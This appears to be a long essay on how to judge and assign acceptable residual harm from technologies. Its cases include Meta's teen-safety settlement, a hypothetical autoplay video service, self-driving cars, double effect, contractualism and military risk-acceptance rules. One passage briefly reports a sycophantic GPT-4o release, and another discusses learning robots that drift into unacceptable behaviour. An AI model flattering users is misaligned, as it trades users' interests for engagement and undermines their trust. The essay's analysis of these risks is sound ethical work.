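Regulating through lawsuits has a weakness. A court hears a case against one company, but if each company fears losing users to the others, none wants to be first to remove a feature that raises viewing time. An industry-wide rule, such as the EU's, has less of this problem because it covers the main competitors together. Limiting a teenager's hours on the feed reduces total exposure but doesn't change what the feed is built to maximise.

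### The states' settlement

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August, and the case settled eight days later. The states accused Meta of deliberately designing addictive features, hiding their dangers and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL* reports that, before the trial, the judge called the states' proposed penalty of $1.4 trillion "unreasonable" and said Meta's figure of $4 million was "not even a slap on the hand".

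Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion in a settlement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. About $12 billion is guaranteed, which is roughly 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts that revenue at $201 billion. The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

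Meta must limit teenagers' daily use and night-time access, stop push notifications during weekday school hours and hide "like" counts by default. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed. Within a year, Meta must also distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy. Infinite scroll remains, as it does in New Mexico.

Meta will owe the other $5 billion or so, extend its night-time block and tighten its daily limit only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. This condition deals with the concern that stopped the New Mexico judge.

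An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but it does not otherwise have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may therefore never learn whether the time limits reduced harm or moved teenagers to another app.

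The deal leaves individuals and school districts free to continue their own lawsuits. It also ended the trial before a verdict on whether Meta's design broke the law or caused the harm the states alleged.

### The critics' case on causation

Depression and poor sleep have many causes, and an unhappy teenager may use social media more because of the unhappiness. Critics of the lawsuits argue that a jury can't reliably separate these possibilities for one person. Even a perfect randomised trial would show only how a feature affects a group.

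Suppose autoplay raised the rate of a serious sleep disorder from 10 to 15 in 1,000 users. Of the 15 people with the disorder, five would have it because of autoplay. If nothing else distinguished the cases, each claimant would have a one-in-three chance of being among those five. That falls short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in civil cases. If the rate had risen from 10 to 25 instead, the chance would be 15 in 25, or 60%, and every claimant would meet that standard.

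Negligence law can leave everyone uncompensated for a harm that affects thousands, or compensate some people whose illness had another cause. Claimants try to show that their own case is stronger than the average with evidence from their history, such as when their symptoms began and whether they eased after the claimant stopped using the system.

The randomised evidence described earlier does not settle the matter. The experiment on X found no significant effect on wellbeing, but it did not study children or autoplay. The experiment on bedtime reminders in China measured late-night use, not illness.

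Some other kinds of case depend less on proving causation. The Commission can act under the Digital Services Act against a platform that has assessed or mitigated a risk badly, without having to prove that the feed made a particular teenager ill. Consumer-protection law can penalise a company for misleading the public about a danger. Concealment was part of the case against Meta in both New Mexico and Oakland. These claims are easier to connect to what the company did and knew, but winning one doesn't show how much illness the product caused.

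### The critics' case on speech

The other main objection is that regulating a feed means regulating speech. Claimants say they are suing over design, but critics reply that autoplay would hook nobody if the clips were blank. They argue that the harm comes from what people watch, so Section 230 should protect the platform. Claimants answer that the same clips do less harm when a viewer has to choose each one. A randomised trial could test that claim by keeping the available clips the same and changing only autoplay.

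American platforms can also invoke the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. It left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds solely to users' behaviour. The ruling would therefore not settle whether the invented video service's feed, which ranks clips by predicted viewing time, is protected.

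The law may treat each feature differently. In 2025 a federal appeals court left most of a California law on addictive feeds for minors in place for the time being, but blocked its restriction on showing minors "like" counts. Meta has now agreed to hide those counts from teenagers by default. A settlement can include terms that a legislature might not be able to impose, because the company has consented to them.

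The two defences also conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after trying a choking "challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. Another appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not protect them. Other courts have read Section 230 more broadly. If they follow this decision, a company that calls its ranking its own expression will strengthen its First Amendment defence but lose the protection of Section 230.

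## Judging whether the remaining harm is acceptable

A harm isn't acceptable just because the company responsible obeyed the law or because the people harmed put up with it. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) defines social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a new technology, and ethical acceptability as a judgement that takes into account the moral issues the technology raises. Surveys that measure social acceptance therefore can't establish that a harm is ethically acceptable.

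One of Taebi's examples is a planned uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. The company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they apparently did. It had not told them exactly what kind of plant it was, although enrichment carries radiological risks, and never gave them a quantitative estimate of the danger. It also consulted communities some distance away but ignored those closest to the proposed sites.

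People can also accept a risk because they are in a weak position. Compensation is legitimate when it makes up for an unequal burden, but it can become a bribe. Taebi warns that if consent were the only test for where to put nuclear waste, richer countries might regularly send theirs to poorer ones, which are more likely to need the money.

If the invented video service never told its regular viewers how much sleep they lose to autoplay, their continued viewing doesn't show that they accept the loss. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* derives the tolerable level of residual risk largely from a "tacit social consensus", and observes that people already accept many AI applications subconsciously. But people who haven't noticed a system can't have judged its risks. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* distinguishes accepting a risk, which means judging it sufficiently justified, from enduring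 it without endorsing it.

People can oppose an acceptable risk or tolerate an unacceptable one. But Taebi thinks ethicists still need to hear from the people affected, who have local knowledge and a moral right to be informed about risks that others impose on them. Taebi recommends combining their views with ethical theory through wide reflective equilibrium, a method introduced by the philosopher John Rawls. A person compares their judgements about particular cases with general principles and broader moral theories, revising any of these until they fit together. An assessor can use the tests below in this way. A principle that gives an absurd answer in a clear case probably needs changing, but a convincing principle can also change someone's first reaction to a case.

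### Whether the harm is a side-effect at all

Sometimes a harm called a side-effect is how the system achieves its purpose. The term is misleading in those cases, because it suggests that the system would work just as well without the harm.

Many philosophers think this difference matters morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side-effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The usual example compares two wartime bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Many people judge that only the second pilot's mission could be permissible.

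The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional versions of the doctrine, which share four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The encyclopedia adds that any plausible version also requires people to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. It cites the political theorist Michael Walzer, who argued that they must be willing to give up some of the benefit to do so. For the video service, that would mean accepting somewhat fewer minutes watched.

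To apply the third condition, an assessor can imagine removing the harm and ask whether the company would still get what it wanted. If viewers could watch until three in the morning and wake up rested, the service would record just as many minutes, so lost sleep is a side-effect. Compulsive viewing, in which people keep watching although they want to stop, is not a side-effect, because the minutes would fall if those viewers could stop.

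Suppose autoplay adds six minutes of viewing per user per day, and surveys suggest that four of them come from sessions viewers were trying to end. Two-thirds of the increase then depends on compulsion, which the third condition rules out as a way to increase viewing. Those four minutes also do badly on the fourth condition, because they bring in advertising money but do little for the intended goal.

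The ranking model may have increased minutes of use through compulsion without anyone planning it. At that point, the managers have not chosen compulsion as a means. Once they know that these minutes come from compulsive use and set a target that depends on them, they can no longer easily call the compulsion an accident.

### Objections to double effect

The company might reply that it intends only for people to watch, and regrets that some can't stop. Some harms are so closely tied to the means that it is hard to say whether a person intends or only foresees them, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. The encyclopedia reports that no clear solution has emerged. If people may describe their means as narrowly as they like, almost anyone can claim not to have intended the harm.

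Warren Quinn drew the line differently. He treated harm as more serious when someone deliberately involves the victims in something, to further a purpose that depends on their involvement, and harms them by doing so, even if the harm itself isn't useful. The video service keeps people watching because it profits from their watching, so even their lost sleep would fall on the more serious side of Quinn's line. But so would a patient's death during risky surgery, since the surgeon deliberately operates on the patient. Quinn doesn't forbid all such harm, but he requires a greater benefit to justify it. A patient's consent seems to explain much of why surgery is permissible, and neither version of the doctrine mentions consent.

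Quinn's distinction also doesn't depend on how severe the harm is. The man falsely accused in a clip may suffer more than any tired viewer, but the company never set out to involve him.

People are also more likely to call a result intentional when they morally disapprove of it, as Joshua Knobe's experiments found. In the encyclopedia's example, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and towards a worker. Many people may say this person intended the worker's death, but not say so of someone who diverts the trolley to save five people, although the death plays the same part in both plans. Similarly, an assessor who dislikes the video service may call compulsion its method, while an admirer may call it a side-effect. Measuring how many viewing minutes come from unwanted sessions gives them firmer evidence to argue from.

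Critics also complain that the fourth condition requires a sufficient reason for the harm without explaining what would be sufficient, so the judgement depends mostly on other principles. T. M. Scanlon goes further and argues that intentions matter when judging how well someone reasoned, but don't determine whether an action is permissible. A viewer loses the same hour of sleep whether or not the managers intended it.

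Even if Scanlon is right, an assessor should find out whether a harm is a means or a side-effect, because that affects what the company is likely to do next. The video service may be able to reduce a true side-effect without losing viewing time. But if the minutes depend on compulsion, any effective safeguard will lower the number the company is trying to raise, and its managers will have a reason to weaken the safeguard. The doctrine therefore helps identify harms that need closer scrutiny, but it can't determine how much of a genuine side-effect is acceptable.

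### A vehicle that protects its occupants better than pedestrians

A hypothetical driving system replaces human drivers throughout a region of one million people and cuts road deaths from 100 a year to 70. Deaths among people in vehicles fall from 80 to 40, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. (Waymo's published results show no such shift.) These figures are long-run averages, and it would take about two years of data to distinguish the rise in pedestrian deaths from chance.

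The pedestrian deaths are a side-effect, since the occupants would be just as safe if every pedestrian jumped clear. Whether these deaths are acceptable depends partly on who the pedestrians are. Most people are pedestrians at some times and occupants at others. In one hypothetical case, everyone rides and walks equally. In another, 100,000 people never ride in a vehicle and account for half of all pedestrian deaths both before and after the change.

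| Annual deaths per million people | Human drivers | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if all ride and walk equally | 100 | 70 |
| The 900,000 riders, if the other 100,000 never ride | 100 | 61 |
| The 100,000 who never ride | 100 | 150 |

The total is the same in both versions, but in the second the non-riders' risk rises by half. The tests that philosophers and regulators might apply give these results:

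| Test | Everyone rides and walks | 100,000 never ride |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Passes | Passes |
| No worse than the baseline overall | Passes | Passes |
| No group worse off | Depends on whether pedestrians count as a group | Fails |
| Hansson's right against risk | Probably passes | Fails unless non-riders gain in some other way |
| Contractualism, comparing risks in advance | Passes | Fails |
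| Contractualism, comparing the eventual harms | Unclear | Unclear |

### Adding up lives

The net-benefit test permits a system if its total benefits exceed its total harms. The best argument for it is that 30 people a year would otherwise die, each with as much to lose as any pedestrian. When numbers are large, choosing the option with fewer expected deaths also reliably leads to fewer actual deaths. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts this reasoning for seat-belt laws. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 without, the law will save about 100 lives a year.

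Hansson's main objection is that the test ignores who gains and who loses. Under it, a large enough advantage for some people can justify any disadvantage for others. If a different driving system killed no occupants but 69 pedestrians, a count of lives would favour it over the system that kills 30 pedestrians, because its total would be lower. Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which someone must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or 100 people to a 1% chance each. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so the usual calculation requires concentrating the risk on one person, though it seems reasonable to refuse.

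A stricter test requires that the total harm be no greater than under the baseline. The two tests can give different results when a system has other benefits. Suppose a faster driving system caused 105 deaths a year, compared with 100 under the baseline, but saved everyone an hour's travel a day. It might pass a net-benefit test that valued time highly enough, but it would fail the stricter test. The stricter test prevents a company from trading other people's lives for convenience, and nobody has to put a price on a life to apply it.

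The test's weakness is that almost any system passes if the baseline is bad enough. A system that caused 99 deaths would pass, even if a slightly more expensive one would cause 60. The result also changes with the baseline. If automatic brakes would soon have cut deaths among human drivers to 65, the new system would fail with 70. Like net benefit, the test doesn't account for who dies.

### Protecting every group

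A third test requires that no group end up worse off. The argument for it is that nobody should have to die so that other people can travel more safely, especially when those put at risk get nothing in return. The test also gives engineers a reason to keep working on the system. Suppose slowing the vehicles near pavements would bring pedestrian deaths back to 20 a year but raise occupant deaths from 40 to 55. Total deaths would be 75, five more a year than with the original design. The original design is therefore better if the aim is to minimise total deaths, but the group test requires the slower one.

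Those five lives are part of the strongest objection to the test. If the slower design were impossible, the test would reject the new system, and 30 more people would die each year. The test also favours whichever system is already in use. If that were the new system, the test would forbid a return to human drivers, because occupant deaths would rise from 40 to 80.

The result also depends on how the assessor divides people into groups. If everybody rides and walks equally, the "pedestrians" and the "occupants" are the same people, and each of them is safer overall. But if the groups are small enough, at least one will almost always be worse off, such as people over 80 who cross a particular road at night. The assessor should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, and focus most on people who bear the risk without sharing the benefit.

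### A right not to be put at risk

Hansson prefers to start with the individual. He proposes that each person has a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others, but that other considerations can sometimes override this right, though it is difficult to explain when.

Without exceptions, the right would forbid ordinary driving, because anyone who drives through a town has a small chance of killing someone who lives there. Requiring everyone's consent would not help, because each resident could veto every other resident's car and, as Hansson points out, object to their coal fires too. Ignoring risks below some small probability is hard to justify because, as the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, the rights tradition has no similar threshold for small harms. Stealing a pin violates someone's rights, so the tradition has no principled reason to permit imposing a small chance of death.

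Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people have a right not to be exposed to relevant risks without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk. The second right explains why a general ban on driving would wrong people. What counts as a sufficient reason remains an open question.

Hansson reaches an answer by revising a rule several times. One version requires a risk to be outweighed by a benefit to the person exposed to it. Under that version, a pedestrian could stop a stranger's car, because the stranger's journey doesn't benefit the pedestrian. The rule becomes more practical if people can exchange risks. I may expose you to the danger of my driving if you may expose me to the danger of yours, and we both gain. People can also exchange different risks. You might live near a factory whose products I use, while I live near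 one that supplies you.

A system of exchanges can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore permits a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. The best argument for this rule is that it requires the company to justify exposing a particular person to the risk, not just to show that the risk is worth taking in general.

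If everyone rides and walks as much as everyone else, the driving system probably satisfies the rule, because each person accepts more danger on foot in return for much less in a vehicle. People who never ride face the added danger without that benefit. Cheaper deliveries or faster ambulances might benefit them, but someone would have to show that these were worth an extra 50 deaths per million people each year, and that the non-riders had received a fair share of the benefits.

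The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how much of society to count. A company could argue that non-riders benefit from electricity, medicine and everything else that risky industries provide, so society as a whole works to their advantage. Almost any new risk might pass on that view, whereas almost any risk to a non-rider will fail if an assessor counts only the driving system. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs further specification. For a decision about one product, a sensible starting point is to count only benefits that the product provides or that the company is prepared to guarantee.

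### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by Scanlon, also requires a justification to each individual. It holds that an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that people may object only on behalf of a single individual, so they can't add many small complaints together. Endörfer also explains that it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Killing one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort is therefore wrong, because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs.

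Contractualism's main attraction is that it protects people against being outnumbered. This protection is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed, and contractualists disagree about whether to compare the risks people face beforehand or the harms that eventually happen.

Those who hold the *ex ante* view compare people's risks in advance. If 100,000 people never ride, the driving system raises each one's annual risk by 50 in a million. Rejecting it would deny each rider a reduction of about 39 in a million. The non-riders have the stronger individual complaint, so on this view the system is unacceptable, although it saves 30 lives overall.

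The number of riders makes no difference to this result. If there were nine million riders, each with the same reduction in risk, the system would save 350 riders a year and kill five more non-riders. It would still fail, because no individual rider would gain as much as an individual non-rider lost. Even many people who dislike simply adding up lives saved and lost would find this hard to accept.

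On the rival *ex post* view, people compare the full harms that someone will predictably suffer. Endörfer illustrates the difference with aircraft debris that occasionally injures people on the ground. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being seriously injured during their lifetime. On the *ex ante* view, that risk is a smaller burden than giving up air travel, so flying is permissible. On the *ex post* view, around ten people will be seriously injured, and each has a stronger complaint than a passenger who has to give up flying. Air travel would therefore seem impermissible on this view, as would many other ordinary activities.

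The driving system is a harder case for the *ex post* view because people die whether or not it is introduced. A pedestrian who dies under the new system can complain about losing their life, but an occupant who would have survived if it had been introduced has an equally strong complaint. Contractualists disagree about whether the number of people on each side may break such a tie. If it may, the system is acceptable, and if not, the theory gives little guidance.

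Endörfer argues that the *ex ante* view also has trouble explaining what people are owed after they are harmed. In his example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to falling debris. If Jeb can complain only about the risk he faced, any compensation should reflect that risk. For a one-in-a-million chance of a $2 million injury, everyone under the flight path would be owed $2, and Jeb would be owed no more than his neighbours. Endörfer calls this callous. Rahul Kumar, who defends the *ex ante* view, would permit flying only if airlines took proper care and injured people could claim compensation, but Endörfer doubts that the view can justify a right to that compensation. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* likewise concludes that contractualists should adopt an *ex post* approach.

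The argument about compensation is convincing whichever view of permission is right. A company may have good reason to impose a small risk on a million people, but one of them is still left with a serious injury. But while compensation can replace Jeb's lost income, paying a dead pedestrian's family doesn't restore what the pedestrian lost.

In this example, finding out who never rides matters as much as choosing a moral theory. The system passes most of the tests if everyone shares the risks and benefits, but the results differ if a minority bears the extra risk. A company that reports only total deaths leaves out the figure needed to tell which case applies.

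### Limited, justified and open to revision

These tests require somebody to know roughly what the system will do. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) consider robots that continue learning after release, whose behaviour designers can't fully predict. Many researchers try to align such robots with human values, which means making them behave in ways people consider right. Van Lier and colleagues argue this can never fully succeed, because people disagree about values and about who should choose them, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them in all their complexity. Even a closely aligned robot might learn to do something unacceptable, so its designers also need to judge the remaining risk.

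They propose that this residual risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- It is *limited*. There are credible limits to the harm, taking into account its likelihood and severity, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small harms could add up.
- It is *justified*. The people responsible can publicly defend the decision to tolerate it, including who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress.
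- Its assessment is *modifiable*. People can change their judgement when conditions change.

They illustrate the last condition with the example of a playground. Its designers may have protected children well against falls, but the equipment can burn them as summers get hotter. A judgement that was reasonable when the playground opened might need to change, even though the equipment is the same.

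The proposal's main addition is to treat acceptance as temporary. The other tests compare two fixed sets of outcomes, whereas van Lier and colleagues recommend introducing a robot in stages, as a social experiment that its operators can change or stop. The robot would start in organisations such as museums or hospitals, where staff can supervise and restrict it, before entering private homes. A city could likewise introduce the driving system in one district and stop if pedestrian deaths rose. But one district would have so few deaths that detecting a rise might take many years, so the city would also need to track near misses. Stopping the system also couldn't undo the deaths it had already caused. Staged release is therefore most useful for harms that appear quickly and that people can repair.

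The proposal includes a check on whether the burden is fair, but no rule for weighing 40 occupants saved against ten more pedestrians killed. It also doesn't specify how much harm is too much, or at what cost a further precaution becomes unreasonable. Instead, a group of experts and other stakeholders would list what could go wrong in a particular setting, then decide whether the risk is acceptable, unacceptable or acceptable after changes. The paper doesn't explain what should happen if the group disagrees, or how much influence the people at risk should have in it.

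van Lier and colleagues also describe acceptable misalignment as being "of minimal consequence to society". That is a weaker standard than their three conditions. The false accusation has little effect on society as a whole, but it can ruin one man's life. An assessor should use the three conditions and ignore the slogan.

The paper proposes the framework but reports no trial of it. The framework concerns robots that learn new behaviour, but its three conditions depend little on that. Nightly retraining also changes the video service's model, so a judgement about last month's feed may not hold for this month's.

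### Questions for every case

No test is reliable enough to use alone, but the arguments for and against each one show that an assessor needs certain facts whichever test they prefer.

- How severe is the harm to the person it affects most? A list of separate minor harms can hide their combined effect on someone who suffers all of them.
- Can anyone reverse it, and how quickly would they know that they needed to? The video service can remove a false accusation, but it can't make everyone who saw the clip forget it.
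- Who bears the harm, and who gains? Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, distinguish between making decisions about a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. One person may do all three. The greatest concern is for people who are exposed but neither benefit nor have a say, since they depend entirely on how others use their power.
- Did the people exposed consent, and could they have refused? A viewer who understands autoplay and can easily turn it off has a real choice. A pedestrian can't opt out of the city's traffic. Where asking everyone would give each person a veto, the assessor should find out what other influence they had.
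- What else could the company do? The alternatives include a different design, a smaller release and no release at all. Each has its own victims, such as the occupants who would die if the region kept its human drivers.
- What happens to someone who is harmed? They need to be able to discover the cause, make a claim without great expense and receive compensation for the harm they actually suffered. A company that expects injuries can set the money aside before release.

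The answers affect one another, and a mild harm can be less acceptable than a severe one. Suppose everyone in the region rides and walks equally, and engineers have found no safer design. The remaining 70 deaths a year are terrible, but there is a strong case for introducing the system because it makes every person safer. Now suppose the video service leaves autoplay on at night for viewers who have told it they have insomnia. They may lose only half an hour's sleep, but that is hard to justify when the company knows who they are and could switch autoplay off for them until they ask for it, losing only a few minutes of viewing.

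## Who has the authority to accept the remaining harm

The managers of the invented video service can release a new feed whenever they like, so they have the power to make viewers lose sleep and to spread a false accusation. That power doesn't show that they have the right to do either. Similarly, a surgeon has the power to remove a healthy kidney from an unconscious patient, but only the patient can give the surgeon the right to do it.

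Official definitions can hide this difference. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under that definition, the authority can never be wrong, because its willingness makes the risk acceptable. The main voluntary framework for AI risk in the United States doesn't help much either. Van Lier and colleagues point out that it deliberately leaves the tolerable level of risk to organisations, communities, regulators and industry norms, so someone still has to decide which of them should prevail.

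### Engineers and company leaders

Engineers usually know a system's faults best because they ran the tests and know which figures came from a careful trial and which from a guess. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* because cold weather could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. The company's managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

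The case supports giving engineers the power to stop a release, but not the power to accept a harm on other people's behalf. An engineer who estimates that autoplay will make 2,000 viewers lose an hour's sleep has no special knowledge of whether those viewers should bear the loss. The viewers didn't choose the engineer to weigh their interests and can't dismiss one who does it badly. The power to stop a release can also do harm, since an overcautious engineer could hold back a system that would save lives. A company that grants this power therefore needs a quick way to review each use of it.

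Company leaders can see the whole product, control the budget for safeguards and answer to the courts when things go wrong. They also have to make the small decisions, because no public body could approve every one of the 10,000 or more experiments that a large platform runs each year. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) recommends that an organisation take responsibility for managing a risk when it has the information and ability to do so, or has much more of them than others in the supply chain. For an AI model, that organisation will often be the developer.

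This is a good reason to make leaders work to reduce a risk. It doesn't entitle them to decide how much of that risk other people should bear, because the company keeps the revenue while those people suffer the harm. When OpenAI launched a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, it was weighing return visits for itself against risk to its users.

### Users and other affected people

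A viewer who understands what autoplay does, and can easily turn it off, has the best claim to decide about their own sleep. People value rest and entertainment differently, and a company that chose for them would impose one answer on everybody. But many users never learn of the harm, and leaving a default setting on is weak evidence of what they want. Users also cannot consent on behalf of the man in the clip.

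People who bear a harm without using the system should therefore have a say, and others can't reliably guess what they would want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises research on AI in welfare decisions. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when researchers rewarded them for judging recipients' views realistically. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly, so officials can't assume adding one will settle recipients' objections.

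The case against giving affected people the final decision is partly practical. If each of them had a veto, almost no system could operate. Some of them also can't be found in advance. The man in the clip, for example, doesn't know that anyone will accuse him. The people a safer car would save don't know that it would save them, so they are unlikely to attend a public meeting about it, but residents who fear the car probably will.

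### Regulators and legislatures

A regulator can hear from both groups and apply one limit to every company, so no firm loses customers by being the first to add a safeguard. But it usually gets its evidence from the companies it regulates, which also employ many of the experts. It may also become too cautious, because people blame a regulator more readily for a death it allowed than for one it could have prevented by approving something sooner.

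Legislatures have the best claim to decide who should bear losses so that others can gain, because their members answer to voters, including those who will never use the product. But legislatures act slowly and can't examine each system in detail. They also represent only their own citizens, and a model that American lawmakers allow may harm people in countries that had no part in the decision.

The authority could be split according to these strengths. A legislature can decide which harms nobody may impose and set principles for the rest, a regulator can turn those principles into limits, and a company can choose among designs within those limits. Users can then make the choices that affect only themselves. The split works less well when a regulator considers a choice unreasonable but a user considers it reasonable.

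### One rescue or a hundred

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma examines that conflict. She calls a machine a "moral proxy" for the person or body on whose behalf it decides. A moral proxy stands in for a decision-maker, like someone casting an absent friend's vote, whereas a proxy objective stands in for a goal.

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre has to send a team to one of two accidents. Suppose the team will certainly save one person at the nearer accident, while at the farther one it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The farther accident offers 1.5 lives saved on average, so a risk-neutral machine, which considers only averages, would always choose it. Thoma expects many people would choose the certain rescue, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

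Someone who prefers a certain £100 to an even chance of £300 may simply have less use for the extra money. But the third life saved is worth as much as the first, so someone who chooses the certain rescue is avoiding risk for its own sake. Thoma observes that the usual approach to designing AI systems rules out such caution, because it aims to maximise the average value of an objective. She argues that a machine standing in for a human coordinator, who might face such a choice once in a career, should be able to act with the same caution as that person.

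A designer is in a different position, because one rule will decide every case. The table shows what happens if the centre follows the same rule each time and the outcomes are independent.

| Number of choices | Saved by always taking the certain rescue | Average saved by always taking the gamble | Chance that the gamble saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
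| 20 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

Over 100 choices, a designer who always picks the certain rescue will almost certainly let more people die. Thoma concludes that a machine acting for its designer, or for society, should be risk-neutral in each case.

In another of her examples, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside if it stays in its lane. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. A driver might still stay in the lane to rule out killing two people.

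The argument for risk neutrality depends on how large the advantage is. Thoma also considers a gamble with only a 34% chance of saving three people, or 1.02 on average. Over 100 choices, this gamble would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the certain rescue. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 choices.

It also depends on the outcomes being independent. Thoma assumes this, but it may not hold for software, because copies of one program can share a fault. If a single map error decided whether all 100 rescues succeeded or failed, the centre would save either 300 people or none, with equal chances. Repeating the rescues would then not reduce the risk, and the designer would have the same reason for caution as the coordinator, on a much larger scale.

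Thoma suggests letting users choose a machine's attitude to risk when the machine should act for them. If the designer doesn't know what a user would want, the machine could adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Her main reason is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and companies and governments should avoid imposing one view. But in the lane example, the self-driving car's passenger is safe either way, so a personal setting would let the passenger decide how to divide danger between a pedestrian and two strangers. Thoma notes that a compulsory setting is paternalistic only if the choice was the user's to make.

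Gogoll and Müller, whose work Thoma discusses, point out that if drivers choose their own settings, each might choose a selfish one even though all of them would prefer that everyone chose an altruistic one. In that case, users themselves have a reason to want a common rule. Thoma's two examples are harder because they involve no such coordination problem. A cautious user gains nothing when a regulator imposes risk neutrality, and may have to live with a death that resulted from a choice they would never have made.

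Somebody has to choose whose point of view the software will take before programmers can write it, and the usual answer, that designers and users share responsibility, doesn't settle whose it should be. Thoma finds it unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths that users' caution causes across a whole fleet, or to blame one user for a choice that makes sense only across the fleet. She accepts that both options have drawbacks. When a system repeatedly puts third parties at risk, though, the case for taking society's point of view is stronger, because those people belong to society and have no say in a user's settings. That doesn't give the designer the right to speak for society, and a public body has a better claim to do so.

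### How the US military assigns the decision

MIL-STD-882E ties the rank of the person who may accept a risk to how serious the risk is. Analysts rate each hazard by severity, using four categories, and by probability. A grid combines the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low, and a separate Pentagon policy names the official who may accept each level.

| Risk level | Example | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
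|---|---|---|---|
| High | A death that is likely at some time in the life of the equipment | The service's acquisition executive | Yes |
| Serious | A death that is unlikely but possible | The executive officer above the programme manager | Yes |
| Medium | A death so unlikely that planners may assume it won't happen | The programme manager | No |
| Low | A minor injury that happens occasionally and costs no working days | The programme manager | No |

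The official has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, so nobody can approve a hazard on the grounds that the equipment is already in use. One system may need several acceptances, such as one for a test and a later one for regular service. If accident reports show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, the right official has to accept the revised risk.

The arrangement also gives users, who are exposed to the risk, a formal role. Their representative must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, and must be at a level equivalent to the person accepting it, so a junior officer doesn't have to argue with a general. But the representative is a command or agency, not the soldiers who may be ordered to use the equipment. Civilians who live near a test range have no such representative.

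The programme manager who accepts medium risks is also accountable for the programme's cost, schedule and performance, and so has a reason to classify a possible death as too unlikely to need a superior's signature. The top severity category makes this worse because it covers both one death and a hundred. A company that copied this arrangement would need someone outside the product team to check the classifications, and a separate severity category for harm to large numbers of people.

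### Public limits for aircraft, cars and government software

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Under its guidance, a failure that would cause such an accident on a large airliner may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can't relax that limit to once in a million hours, even if its customers want cheaper aircraft.

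But a public limit gives little protection if the company controls the evidence that it has met the limit. The FAA, for example, leaves much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. Boeing gave the agency incomplete information about software that could push down the nose of its 737 MAX, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

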